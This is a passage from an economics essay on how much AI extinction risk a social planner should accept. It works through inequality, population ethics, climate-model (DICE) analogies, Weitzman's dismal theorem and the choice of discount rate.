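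Even the total for labor does not show how much some workers lose. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less in wages than they would without AI, so they would lose from the project even if it were perfectly safe. Restoring their income would take about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare together, and everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. Korinek and colleagues note that no country has made transfers on this scale in response to new technology.

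Compensating workers is harder when AI replaces many of them but does their work only slightly better. In one version of the model, GDP rises by 7.2 percent while labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Making up cognitive workers' losses would take 84 percent of the gain.

In a policy paper, Anthropic describes sharing AI's economic gains widely as the central challenge, ahead of stimulating growth. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider responses that include support for laid-off workers and changes to the taxation and ownership of capital. In a cost-benefit calculation, such policies affect how much risk is acceptable, as well as how fair the outcome is. A planner who wrongly assumes that governments will share the gains will accept too much risk.

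### Why rich and poor people may disagree

People may disagree about the risk even if AI multiplies everyone's consumption by the same amount. As in Jones's rule for how long to use a dangerous AI, richer people accept less risk because v rises with consumption when γ is 1 or more. These are the cutoffs for a tenfold gain:

| Consumption today | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 30% | 26% |
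| $40,000 | 28% | 13% |
| $80,000 | 26% | 6.5% |
| $400,000 | 22% | 1.3% |

At γ = 1, people with different levels of consumption disagree only mildly about how much risk to accept. At γ = 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year would accept 20 times as much risk as someone who consumes $400,000. When γ is below 1, people who consume more would accept more risk. At 0.71, Chetty's average estimate from working hours, the highest acceptable risk rises from 33 percent for someone who consumes $20,000 to 37 percent for someone who consumes $80,000.

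The formula can't be applied to the world's poorest people. Jones points out that v should not fall below 1, because a year of life is worth at least the consumption it makes possible. At γ = 2, v is below 1 for anyone who consumes less than about $11,400 a year. The claim that the very poor would accept enormous risks therefore comes from applying the formula at consumption levels too low for it to be valid.

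In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch, since old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from speed. The same priority lowers the acceptable risk in the unequal project, where four fifths of people get nothing from a successful launch. The results differ because Bostrom's calculations give the benefits to everyone. Someone who argues for speed on behalf of the poor therefore has to show that the poor would receive the benefits.

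It is also unclear who counts as worst off when the benefit is a longer life. Old people have fewer years left than young people but have already lived more. Bostrom imagines a single dose of a treatment that could go to either a 10-year-old or a 20-year-old. Each will die at age 30 without it and could live to age 50 with it. He thinks their claims are equal, or that the 20-year-old's is stronger. If he is right, having already lived longer is not a reason to give someone less priority. Counting those years against the old would favor a later launch.

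### People who do not exist yet

The decision also affects whether future people will exist, and views differ on how to count them. Under the total view, a planner adds up the utility of everyone who will ever live, so extinction destroys the value of all future lives. Under the average view, the planner considers how well people live on average, regardless of how many there are. A third view counts only people who exist now, so extinction is exactly as bad as their deaths.

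If a tenfold gain lasts as long as humanity does and there is no other growth, all three views can give the same cutoff of 13 percent, because future lives add to both the possible gain and the possible loss.

The views differ if later generations would become just as rich without the project, so that only people alive today gain from it. If everyone born later will have ten times today's consumption with or without the project, and k later generations of the same size follow, the cutoff on the total view is 13 percent divided by 1 + k. That is 6.5 percent with one later generation and 1.3 percent with nine. The cutoff for a planner who counts only existing people stays at 13 percent.

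The gap is much wider for longer lives. Bostrom's cutoff of 97 percent comes from comparing 40 remaining years with 1,400 for people now alive. Suppose a hundred later generations of the same size would live 1,400 years each even without an early launch, because researchers eventually make the technology safe. An immediate launch then risks 140,000 years of life per person alive today to gain 1,360, and the cutoff on the total view is 1 percent. Counting future generations has a smaller effect in Jones's calculation of safety spending, where including one generation nearly doubles the best budget.

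*The Paradox of Doom* contrasts a selfish person with a dynasty. The selfish person sees no difference between dying alone and dying along with everyone else, since their own life ends either way. In a dynasty, children replace the people who die, so the family line can survive the deaths of its members but not the extinction of humanity.

### Bentham, Mill and Rawls

Growiec and Prettner set out three social welfare functions, named after the philosophers Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. With C for total consumption and S(t) for the probability that humanity survives to time t, they are

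- Benthamite: ∫ e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u(C(t)) · S(t) dt
- Millian: ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(C(t)) · S(t) dt
- Rawlsian: ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(min cᵢ(t)) · S(t) dt

The Benthamite function represents the total view, and the Millian function represents the average view. The Rawlsian function counts only the consumption of the worst-off person. Growiec and Prettner present all three as goals that an AI running the economy might pursue. They expect a Benthamite AI to create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living. A Millian AI would aim for a small population, which could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing". A Rawlsian AI would redistribute until everyone consumed the same amount.

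The first two functions are unusual because they apply u to total consumption instead of adding up or averaging each person's utility. The distribution of consumption therefore makes no difference, so the project that enriches one fifth of people looks as good as the one that enriches everyone. Textbook versions of both views would value the two projects differently. The paper also gives a more general function that allows for inequality aversion, but leaves this out of its numerical results.

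If population grows at a steady rate n, switching from the Millian to the Benthamite function only lowers the discount rate from ρ to ρ − n. In Jones's second model with γ = 2 and growth of 10 percent, lowering the effective rate from 2 to 1 percent reduces the cutoff from 4.9 to 3.5 percent. Sharing the gains unequally changes the cutoff more. If the population is shrinking, the switch raises the discount rate. Adjusting the discount rate by n does not work if AI itself changes population growth, as it would by extending lives or taking control of births.

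### Objections to each view

The best-known objection to the total view is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of happy people, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living has a higher total utility. For example, if 8 billion people each have a utility of 6, a population of more than 480 billion people who each have a utility of 0.1 would be better on this view.

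A planner with limited resources would stop well short of that. If total consumption is fixed, adding people raises total utility only until v falls to 1. At γ = 2, a planner starting with 8 billion people at $40,000 a year would prefer 28 billion at about $11,400, each with a utility of 3.5. These lives are well above the zero point, but many people would still find the exchange unattractive. Defenders of the total view reply that nobody can properly imagine such large numbers, and that a life worth living is by definition good for the person living it.

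The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it implies that adding someone with a utility of 5 to a world where the average is 6 makes that world worse, even if the person is glad to be alive and harms nobody. How bad extinction is on this view depends on how the planner takes the average. The Millian function averages over the people alive at each moment and then adds up those averages, so extinction is a great loss. A planner who averages over everyone who ever lives could prefer extinction if future lives would be worse than past ones.

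Counting only existing people fits the view that someone who is never born isn't deprived of anything. But it would permit a policy that slightly benefits people today and makes everyone born later miserable. It is also awkward to apply when a decision takes effect years later. The delays Bostrom finds best can exceed a decade, so some of the people at risk on the launch date would be children who did not exist when the planner chose it.

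The Rawlsian function protects people who might be sacrificed to raise total welfare, but it counts only the welfare of the worst-off person. If a project made all but one of 8 billion people ten times richer and left the worst-off person's life unchanged, a Rawlsian planner would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe.

A planner who is unsure which view is right could try to combine them. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that the existing-people view might be one voice in a "moral parliament". Adding the totals from different views would leave the existing-people view with little influence. In the example with a hundred later generations, giving it and the total view equal weight would produce a cutoff of 1.9 percent, because the total view includes about a hundred times as many years. In a parliament, each view could instead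 have a fixed share of the votes, however many lives it includes.

### Who decides

All these calculations assume a planner who acts for everyone. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the actual decision. They believe these people's public appearances and careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Competition between companies or countries could also push leaders into a gamble they would otherwise refuse. Humanity would then behave as if it were much less cautious than the average person.

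In the unequal project, a decision-maker with γ = 1 who expects to be among the winners has a cutoff of 39 percent. The cutoff for the whole population at γ = 2 is 3.2 percent. Any risk between the two would be attractive to the decision-maker but bad for the population as a whole.

Growiec and Prettner suggest that their results for γ of 1 or below partly reflect decisions by such leaders. Those results may help predict what will happen, but they are a poor guide to what a planner should accept on behalf of everyone else.

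Wealth alone would not explain the leaders' willingness to take risks. At γ = 2, someone who consumes a hundred times the average should accept a risk of only about 0.1 percent for a tenfold gain, far less than an ordinary person should. Leaders who accept more may have a low γ or believe the danger is small. They may also want something other than consumption. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want to speed up AI.

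Decision-makers who want to survive may still take more risk than is good for humanity, because their own deaths are a small part of what extinction would destroy. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes from this that sharing better safety techniques with them will not always reduce the risk to everyone else, since they may then go ahead with a launch they would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

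## How climate models put catastrophe into the sum

Economists were weighing growth against a global danger long before they turned to AI. Yale economist William Nordhaus began building the DICE model (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy) around 1990, and governments have used it to put a price on carbon emissions. GATE, Epoch AI's growth model, uses this general approach but leaves out the part that represents harm. Climate economists have argued about that part for decades, and much of their argument applies to AI too.

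### From a ton of carbon to a loss of welfare

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the 2023 version of DICE. It moves forward in steps of five years, and each step has the same sequence:

1. Workers and capital produce the world's gross output. Productivity grows at a rate set in advance, and population follows UN projections.
2. Production releases greenhouse gases in proportion to output, minus whatever society pays to avoid.
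3. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere. Each doubling of its concentration eventually warms the planet by 3 °C.
4. Warming destroys a share of output, Ω.
5. People consume part of what is left and invest the rest.
6. The planner converts consumption per person into utility, multiplies it by population, discounts it and adds it to the total.

If Λ is the share of output spent on cutting emissions, the amount left in step 5 is

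(1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × gross output

The damage function in step 4 is a simple curve. With T as the warming in °C since preindustrial times, the published figures fit

Ω = 0.344 percent × T²

so damage is 3.1 percent of output at 3 °C and 7 percent at 4.5 °C. Just over half of the 3.1 percent comes from a survey of published studies. Barrage and Nordhaus add 1 percentage point for tipping points in the climate, and half a point, by their own judgment, for everything the studies miss.

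The planner then looks for the path of emission cuts that gives the highest total welfare:

| Policy | Warming in 2100 | Damage in 2100 | Gain over current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 3.6 °C | 4.4% of output | – |
| Paris pledges, extended | about 3 °C | 3.1% | $85 trillion |
| Highest welfare | 2.6 °C | 2.3% | $120 trillion |
| Limit of 2 °C | 2 °C | 1.4% | $107 trillion |

The model also estimates the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. An extra ton slightly lowers consumption in many later years, and the social cost of carbon is the discounted sum of those losses. Under current policy, it was $66 for a ton emitted in 2020. A constant discount rate of 5 percent gives $32 and 1 percent gives $485, which is why Nordhaus and the British economist Nicholas Stern argued so fiercely about the discount rate.

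DICE has no survival term, S(t), and its population follows the UN's projections however much the planet warms, so the model cannot represent human extinction. A catastrophe can only appear as lower consumption, in an economy whose productivity keeps growing.

The best policy's gain of $120 trillion is only 1.8 percent of the present value of all future consumption. With v = 6, a permanent 1.8 percent rise in consumption is worth about as much as removing a 0.3 percent chance of extinction.

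### How large the damage is

Recent estimates of the damage are far higher than earlier ones. Most earlier studies compared a country's output in its warmer and cooler years and found that a permanent rise of 1 °C lowers GDP by 1 to 3 percent. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), Bilal and Känzig instead use global temperature, which departs from its trend in some years because of volcanoes, solar cycles and El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific. They track world GDP after each departure and scale the result to a shock of 1 °C. Output per person is 14 percent lower after six years, with a confidence interval of 6 to 22 percent. Because about half of the warming fades in that time, they calculate that a permanent rise of 1 °C would lower output by more than 20 percent.

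Bilal and Känzig argue that droughts, storms and extreme rain depend more on the oceans and the global atmosphere than on any one country's temperature. Studies of local temperature filter out whatever affects all countries at once, so they miss most of this harm. Four kinds of extreme weather account for about half of the effect that Bilal and Känzig find.

In their main scenario, the planet warms by another 2 °C by 2100, and GDP per person ends up 53 percent lower than it would otherwise be. The social cost of carbon exceeds $1,200 a ton. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, published in *Nature* four years before their 2026 revision, estimated it at $185, which was already 3.6 times the official US figure.

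The 53 percent loss is relative to a richer future. If output per person would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, people in 2100 would still be about twice as rich as in 2024, even with this loss. Bilal and Känzig estimate that the welfare loss is equivalent to a permanent 35 percent cut in consumption. With v = 6, that is as bad as a 7 percent chance of extinction if γ = 1, or a 9 percent chance if γ = 2. Both are higher than the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 percent.

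It is unclear how reliable the new figures are. Curtin and Burgess, in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, argue that nobody can reliably estimate climate damage from past GDP. The method assumes that a tenth of a degree of warming from El Niño does the same harm as a tenth of a degree of global warming, although the two bring different weather. According to Curtin's summary, results from the data that Bilal and Känzig used to calibrate their damage function are sensitive to El Niño. Bilal and Känzig report similar estimates when they exclude El Niño. Their longer dataset gives steadier results but leaves out many of the countries most exposed to the climate.

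In December 2025, researchers in Potsdam retracted another prominent estimate of climate damage, a *Nature* study, after two published critiques (PIK, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* reports that the global result depended heavily on faulty data from Uzbekistan, but that the researchers stand by their main conclusions.

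### What goods cannot replace

A damage function expressed as a share of GDP treats every loss as a loss of goods. If warming destroys a coral reef worth $1 billion and the economy grows by $1 billion, the planner sees no change.

In *An Even Sterner Review*, Sterner and Persson (2008) object to holding the price of the reef constant. As manufactured goods become abundant and nature scarcer, people will give up more goods to keep what is left of nature. In the extreme case of food, losing 1 percent of the world's harvest would cost little, but losing all of it would cost far more than agriculture's share of GDP.

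They replace consumption in the utility function with a bundle of ordinary goods, C, and environmental goods, E:

[(1 − s) × C^(1−1/σ) + s × E^(1−1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here s is the share of environmental goods, which they set at 10 percent, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which they set at 0.5. The price of environmental goods relative to ordinary ones then rises at a rate of

(growth of C − growth of E)/σ

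If consumption grows by 2 percent a year and nature stays as it is, the price rises by 4 percent a year, or about fiftyfold in a century.

The change has a large effect on policy. Sterner and Persson ran an older version of DICE with Nordhaus's high discount rate. Without relative prices, the best policy let the planet warm by more than 3.5 °C. Including them limited warming to slightly more than 2 °C, about the same as with Stern's very low discount rate. Doubling the share of environmental goods to 20 percent brought emissions to zero by 2075. But when they raised the elasticity to 1, relative prices made almost no difference.

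Drupp and Hänsel (2019) explain in *Relative Prices and Climate Policy* that DICE does not really treat nature as perfectly replaceable, because it counts damage as a percentage of output. In an economy ten times as large, the same warming destroys ten times as many dollars' worth of output, so the price of nature already rises in step with income. This is close to assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1. Under their central assumptions, adding relative prices raises the social cost of carbon by more than 40 percent and lowers peak warming by half a degree. The effect is smaller than Sterner and Persson's and still depends mostly on the elasticity, which is very hard to measure for something as broad as "nature".

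The same reasoning applies to an AI that multiplies consumption by ten but cannot produce more nature or certain other things people value. With Sterner and Persson's numbers, multiplying goods by ten while E stays the same makes the bundle only 5.3 times as large. If utility today stays at 6, the risk cutoff falls from 28 to 22 percent at γ = 1 and from 13 to 12 percent at γ = 2.

Infinite consumption with today's E is worth only as much as ten times today's bundle. If the project also cuts E below a tenth of its present level, people are worse off than now however much they consume. A planner who worried about losing political control or human company could include those in E, but would have to guess both the share and the elasticity.

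Deaths cause a similar problem. *The mortality cost of carbon* adds heat deaths to an earlier version of DICE, as a loss of welfare measured in consumption. This is better than leaving them out, but it still assumes that enough extra goods for some people can make up for the deaths of others. That assumption may be tolerable for a small rise in mortality, but it fails for extinction because nobody would be left to receive the goods.

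### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that a planner's calculation may break down completely if the planner stops assuming that damage is modest and admits that nobody knows how bad climate change could get. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

It concerns how much a society should give up today to be sure of one more unit of consumption in the distant future. The answer is proportional to the expected marginal utility of consumption at that time:

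E[c^(−γ)]

At γ = 2, an extra unit of consumption becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves, so its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Its average value across possible outcomes can still be finite if outcomes become less likely fast enough as they get worse.

Suppose the number of times that consumption halves follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Eleven halvings are then about 36,000 times less likely than ten, while an extra unit of consumption is worth only four times as much after the eleventh halving as after the tenth. The planner can therefore ignore everything beyond the first few halvings.

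Now suppose the probability of n halvings is proportional to 1/n³. This distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve. Eleven halvings are 75 percent as likely as ten, but an extra unit is worth four times as much, so the outcome with eleven halvings adds three times as much to the average as the outcome with ten. Twelve halvings add even more. The sum has no limit, and neither does the amount society should pay. With a lower γ, the contributions start growing later, but they eventually grow for any γ above zero.

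Weitzman thinks the tails must be fat because people have to learn about the climate from limited evidence. Even if the true distribution were a bell curve, nobody would know exactly how wide it was. A planner has to average over all the widths that fit the evidence, including some very large ones, and this average has a fat tail. More observations help, but they provide little information about events far more extreme than any on record.

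He also roughly estimated a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C of warming within about two centuries, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C. He based these figures on 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, with an allowance for gases released by thawing soils, and assumed that governments would tighten their climate policies only gradually.

DICE's damage curve gives strange results for extreme warming. At 10 °C of warming, it implies a loss of 34 percent of output, which a few decades of growth would offset. At 20 °C, it implies a loss of 138 percent, which is impossible. Barrage and Nordhaus warn against using the curve above 4 °C, but a model that is reliable only up to that point leaves out the outcomes that most worry Weitzman. Stern complains in *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change* that many economic models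 come close to ruling out catastrophe by assumption.

Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only "under limited conditions" on the nature of the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. Both matter in the example above, because the average is finite if the tail is thin or if the value of an extra unit of consumption has a maximum, however poor people become.

The economist Antony Millner sorts the criticisms into three groups in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*. Some critics consider the theorem irrelevant to climate policy, some doubt that the tails are fat, and some reject its assumptions about utility near zero consumption. Millner accepts that the first two objections are formally valid, but thinks economists can extend the theorem to meet them. He finds the third objection stronger, but accepting it means someone has to decide how bad a catastrophe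 is.

Millner also shows that a limit on each person's utility does not always remove the infinity. The priority view, for example, adds up g(u) instead of u, so the result depends on g. If g is a square root, death counts as zero and the loss is finite. If g is a logarithm, g(u) falls to minus infinity as utility approaches zero, so even a tiny chance of death outweighs any benefit.

Catastrophes that change population size pose a further difficulty, because total and average welfare can then rank outcomes differently. Méjean and colleagues note in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* that most of the climate literature has ignored how to value such changes. Millner proposes a welfare function for populations of varying size that gives catastrophes less weight than the usual functions do.

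### A finite value of survival

Weitzman removes the infinity by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be. He sets the limit using a number similar to the value of a statistical life. This number measures how much consumption people would give up to lower the risk of civilization's extinction. He expects it to be very large and says the whole analysis then depends on it.

In the cutoff calculations, v plays this role. If the planner treats any fall in consumption below the zero point as equivalent to extinction, no outcome is worse than zero. At γ = 2, present consumption is 1 + v times the zero point, and an extra dollar is never worth more than (1 + v)² times its value today.

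| v, at γ = 2 | Highest value of an extra dollar, compared with today | Consumption given up forever to avoid a 1% risk of extinction | Risk cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (what Americans pay for safety) | 49 times | 5.7% | 14% |
| 46 (zero point of $1,000 a year) | 2,209 times | 32% | 2.1% |
| 47,000 (zero point of $1 a year) | 2.2 billion times | 99.8% | 0.002% |

All the results are finite, but in the last row the planner would give up nearly everything to avoid a 1 percent risk, almost as if the result were infinite. Growiec and Prettner's results imply the value of 47,000, so their extreme caution about AI at γ = 2 is close to the result of a dismal theorem.

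A modeler who wanted to add extinction to DICE might set damage at 100 percent of output, but the welfare loss would again be infinite whenever γ is 1 or more. Setting damage just below 100 percent would make the welfare loss finite, but its size would depend on the arbitrary choice of percentage. At γ = 2 and with no separate value for being alive, utility is −1 today, −100 after a 99 percent loss of output and −1,000 after a 99.9 percent loss.

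### Infinite gains

Economic models of AI can produce the same kind of infinity as consumption grows without limit. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, so a planner offered Jones's singularity would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

The expected gain from success can be infinite even if the planner does not expect infinite consumption. If γ = 0.71, Chetty's average estimate from working hours, each doubling of consumption raises the utility from it by about 22 percent. If the probability of AI doubling consumption n times is also proportional to 1/n³, the probability at first falls faster than utility rises. Beyond the 15th doubling, when people are 33,000 times richer than today, utility rises faster than the probability falls. Each further doubling then adds more to expected utility than the one before, so the expected gain is infinite. Under this formula, a small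 chance of a 33,000-fold gain settles whether to risk everyone's life, which very few people would accept.

The two infinities lead to opposite policies, since Weitzman's planner would give up almost anything for safety while the AI planner would accept almost any danger. Both can occur at once when γ = 1, because logarithmic utility has no lower or upper bound. If success might bring infinite consumption and failure might reduce consumption to zero, expected utility is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Setting the utility of death at zero removes the negative infinity but leaves the positive one, so a modeler who fixes only the problem climate economists noticed will still get a planner who is reckless about AI.

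A γ above 1 puts a ceiling on utility, which removes the upper infinity. The last column of the table gives the cutoffs, which again depend on v. Sterner and Persson's bundle has a similar effect even at γ = 1. If machines can't produce more of E, infinite consumption is worth no more than a tenfold rise in everything, and the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 100 to 28 percent. The planner then needs an estimate of how well goods can replace everything else.

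### More than one catastrophe

Society faces other possible catastrophes besides climate change and AI, and Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that it cannot judge them one at a time. Averting all of them may not be worth the cost, even if averting each one alone would be.

For example, suppose three independent threats each have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Society can eliminate any one of them by giving up 30 percent of its consumption forever. With γ = 2 and v = 6, expected welfare is

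| Threats eliminated | Chance of survival | Consumption left | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% | 4.37 |
| One | 81% | 70% | 4.51 |
| Two | 90% | 49% | 4.46 |
| All three | 100% | 34% | 4.08 |

Eliminating any one of the three threats is worthwhile, but each sacrifice leaves people poorer and so makes the next one more painful. Eliminating all three is the worst of the four outcomes, worse than doing nothing. Society would still choose it if it assessed each threat in a separate cost-benefit study and acted on the results.

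The effect arises only when the costs are large. If each threat had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and cost 1 percent of consumption to eliminate, society should eliminate all three. Most proposed spending on AI safety is small enough for the same conclusion to apply. It may not apply to slowing AI down if that means giving up a large part of future growth.

Other dangers also affect how much AI risk is acceptable, as Binder's model of deployment risk allows for. If pandemics and wars have a 20 percent chance of ending humanity with or without the AI project, W₀ and W₁ both fall by a fifth and the cutoff stays at 13 percent. If a successful AI would eliminate those dangers, only W₀ falls, and the cutoff is

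p* = 1 − (0.8 × 6)/6.9 = 30 percent

An AI that made it easier to engineer pandemics would have the opposite effect. A planner therefore needs an estimate of how AI affects every other large risk, which growth models don't provide.

### Precision without evidence

Robert Pindyck, Martin's coauthor, doubts that integrated assessment models should guide policy. He writes that neither theory nor data supports the damage functions in most of them, in a passage quoted in a book review from the Independent Institute. He thinks the models give policymakers a false impression of precision, because a result such as $66 a ton looks like a measurement but depends on a curve that someone chose.

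Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that damage remains highly uncertain, but they defend simple models as a way to see the trade-off between present and future consumption. They also point out that several current models give similar social costs of carbon when they use the same discount rate.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models that rely on similar damage studies will tend to agree even if those studies share a mistake. Bilal and Känzig's estimate is also many times higher. Half of DICE's damage comes from published studies, so Pindyck overstates his case when he says there is no evidence at all. But he is right that these studies can't support a damage curve for 10 °C, since they cover only modest warming.

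Economic models of AI risk are more exposed to his criticism. Physicists can calculate roughly how much a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but no comparable calculation links an AI system's computing power to the chance that people lose control of it, and Jones admits to making up his hazard rates. This is a good reason to report cutoffs rather than a single recommended policy. Calculating a cutoff still requires values for γ and v, but not for p.

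The lack of a physical link also makes it hard to devise an AI equivalent of the social cost of carbon. A carbon tax works because every ton does about the same harm, whoever emits it. Most AI training runs probably add nothing to the risk of extinction, while one might account for nearly all of it, so a uniform tax on computing power would mostly fall on harmless projects.

### Where the large gain changes the answer

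Weitzman's argument supports strong climate policy partly because insurance against catastrophe is affordable. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that cutting net emissions to zero would have cost 11 percent of output in 2020 and will cost 2.7 percent in 2100. People who pay this keep nearly all of the future growth in their income, because other sources of energy can replace fossil fuels.

These costs can go into the cutoff formula. At γ = 2 and v = 6, saving 2.7 percent of output by not cutting emissions would justify an extinction risk of at most 0.4 percent, and saving 11 percent would justify at most 1.8 percent. The cutoff for the AI project is 13 percent, because rejecting the project means giving up a tenfold rise in consumption. A planner could therefore consistently reject a 5 percent chance of extinction from burning coal and accept the same chance from AI.

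This difference would mostly disappear if society could get AI's benefits by a safer route, as it can replace coal with solar power. If a slower, safe form of AI would multiply consumption by nine instead of ten, the dangerous form would offer only the increase from nine to ten, and its cutoff would be 0.2 percent.

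## Discounting when survival is uncertain

Lowering the discount rate from 5 to 1 percent raises DICE's social cost of carbon fifteenfold. Those rates apply to future consumption. The Ramsey formula connects them to the rate of pure time preference, ρ, which applies to future utility. A planner who confuses the two kinds of rate can give almost no weight to deaths later this century, especially if AI makes the economy grow fast.

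### The Ramsey formula

Suppose a planner takes a dollar from people today and invests it at an interest rate r, so that people t years from now receive e^(rt) dollars. The loss today is u′(c₀), and the gain is

e^(−ρt) × e^(rt) × u′(c_t)

With constant curvature, u′(c) is c^(−γ). If consumption grows at rate g, an extra dollar at time t therefore adds e^(−γgt) times as much utility as one today. The gain equals the loss when

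r = ρ + γg

This r is the consumption discount rate. A later dollar counts for less because of the delay itself (ρ) and because the people who receive it are richer (γg).

Stern's 2006 review for the British government and Nordhaus's DICE model of 2008 used very different numbers:

| | ρ | γ | g | r | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247,000 |
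| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,100 |
| AI growth | 1% | 2 | 10% | 21% | Less than a tenth of a cent |

Stern would pay 60 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same harm a century from now. They argued mostly about ρ, but ρ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their discount rates. The rest comes from differences in γ and g.

The last row follows from the assumptions, even though it looks absurd. After a century of 10 percent growth, people would be 22,000 times richer than today, and at γ = 2 another dollar would add almost nothing to their welfare. If people were sure such growth was coming, few would save at ordinary interest rates, so rates would have to rise toward 21 percent.

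### Two ways to choose ρ

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones. Stern agrees that a person's date of birth is no reason to give their welfare less weight. He sets ρ above zero only because future people may never exist.

Nordhaus instead chooses ρ and γ so that his model reproduces the returns people earn on their investments. If other investments pay 5.5 percent, a dollar grows to $245 in a century, while a dollar in a climate project that pays 1.4 percent grows to $4. Descendants would be better off with the 5.5 percent investment, but only if someone makes it and leaves them the proceeds.

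Very low values of ρ also have awkward implications for saving. In a simple economy where savings always earn a return R, the best share of income to save is (R − ρ)/(γR). The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that with a 4 percent return, Stern's values imply saving 97.5 percent of income. Raising γ to 2 lowers the share to 49 percent, so the objection applies as much to Stern's γ as to his ρ.

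People's behavior doesn't imply a single discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* cites an average of about 33 percent a year in experiments with adults, compared with about 5 percent in models of whole economies. People are also less patient about health than about money. They are impatient partly because they might die before they can enjoy what they save, which is a poor reason for a society that outlives them to neglect its future. For decisions about extinction, the ethical case for a low ρ is stronger than the case based on market rates, because those rates reflect how people trade consumption within their own lives and offer little guidance on whether later lives should exist.

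Experts agree more about r than about its parts. For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts. The median recommendation for r was 2 percent, and over three-quarters of them found that rate acceptable. The most common answer for ρ was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent. Putting the median answers into the Ramsey formula gives

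0.5 + 1 × 1.6 = 2.1 percent

but the mean answers give 3.4 percent, well above the mean recommendation of 2.3 percent. Most of the experts did not apply the simple formula when they chose a rate.

### The rates governments use

Official discount rates usually apply to consumption or investment. According to Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, the US budget office recommended 10 percent in its first guidelines and lowered this to 7 percent in 1992. The office used market interest rates as a rough benchmark. In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, its guidance on analyzing regulations, it asks agencies for results at both 7 percent, for effects on investment, and 3 percent, for effects on consumption.

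In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2 percent, which fell gradually to 1.1 percent for effects in the distant future. The draft had proposed 1.7 percent. Cordes, one of eight invited reviewers, objected that this figure was falsely precise and came partly from years when monetary policy had kept interest rates low. He suggested that 3 percent might be easier to defend, with a low alternative of 2 percent and a high one of 4 or 5.

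Starting in March 2024, the revision applied to newly proposed rules, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, but it lasted less than a year. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). The office did so on February 12. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also restored the 1992 version of a companion circular on federal programs. The Environmental Protection Agency has told its staff to return to the older rates, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The White House list of budget-office memoranda shows no further change to Circular A-4 through June 2026.

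A harm of $1 million in 50 years is worth $368,000 today at the abandoned 2 percent rate, $223,000 at 3 percent and $30,000 at 7 percent.

Britain uses the Ramsey formula. Cordes gives its rate as

1.5 + 1.0 × 2.0 = 3.5 percent

A planner can't put these figures into an economic model of AI as values of ρ. With growth of 2 percent, the American rate of 3 percent implies a ρ of 1 percent if γ is 1. If γ is 2, ρ is −1 percent, which would give future utility more weight than present utility.

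Fixed discount rates also rely on growth staying roughly normal. With γ = 2 and ρ = 1 percent, if the economy grew by 10 percent a year and an agency kept discounting at 3 percent, the agency would give a dollar received 50 years from now about 8,000 times too much weight.

### Why deaths need a lower rate

Suppose a safety measure would save one year of someone's life 50 years from now. With ρ = 1 percent, γ = 2 and growth of 2 percent, r is 5 percent. An agency that values a life-year at $250,000 and discounts it at 5 percent gets a present value of $20,500.

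The agency errs by valuing a future year of life at today's price. In 50 years people will consume 2.7 times as much, so they will pay far more to stay alive. With v = 6 today, a life-year will be worth about $2 million then. Discounted at 5 percent, that is $168,000 today, eight times the agency's figure.

This holds more generally. The dollar value of a life-year grows at a rate of γg + g/v. Subtracting this from the consumption discount rate leaves

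ρ + γg − (γg + g/v) = ρ − g/v

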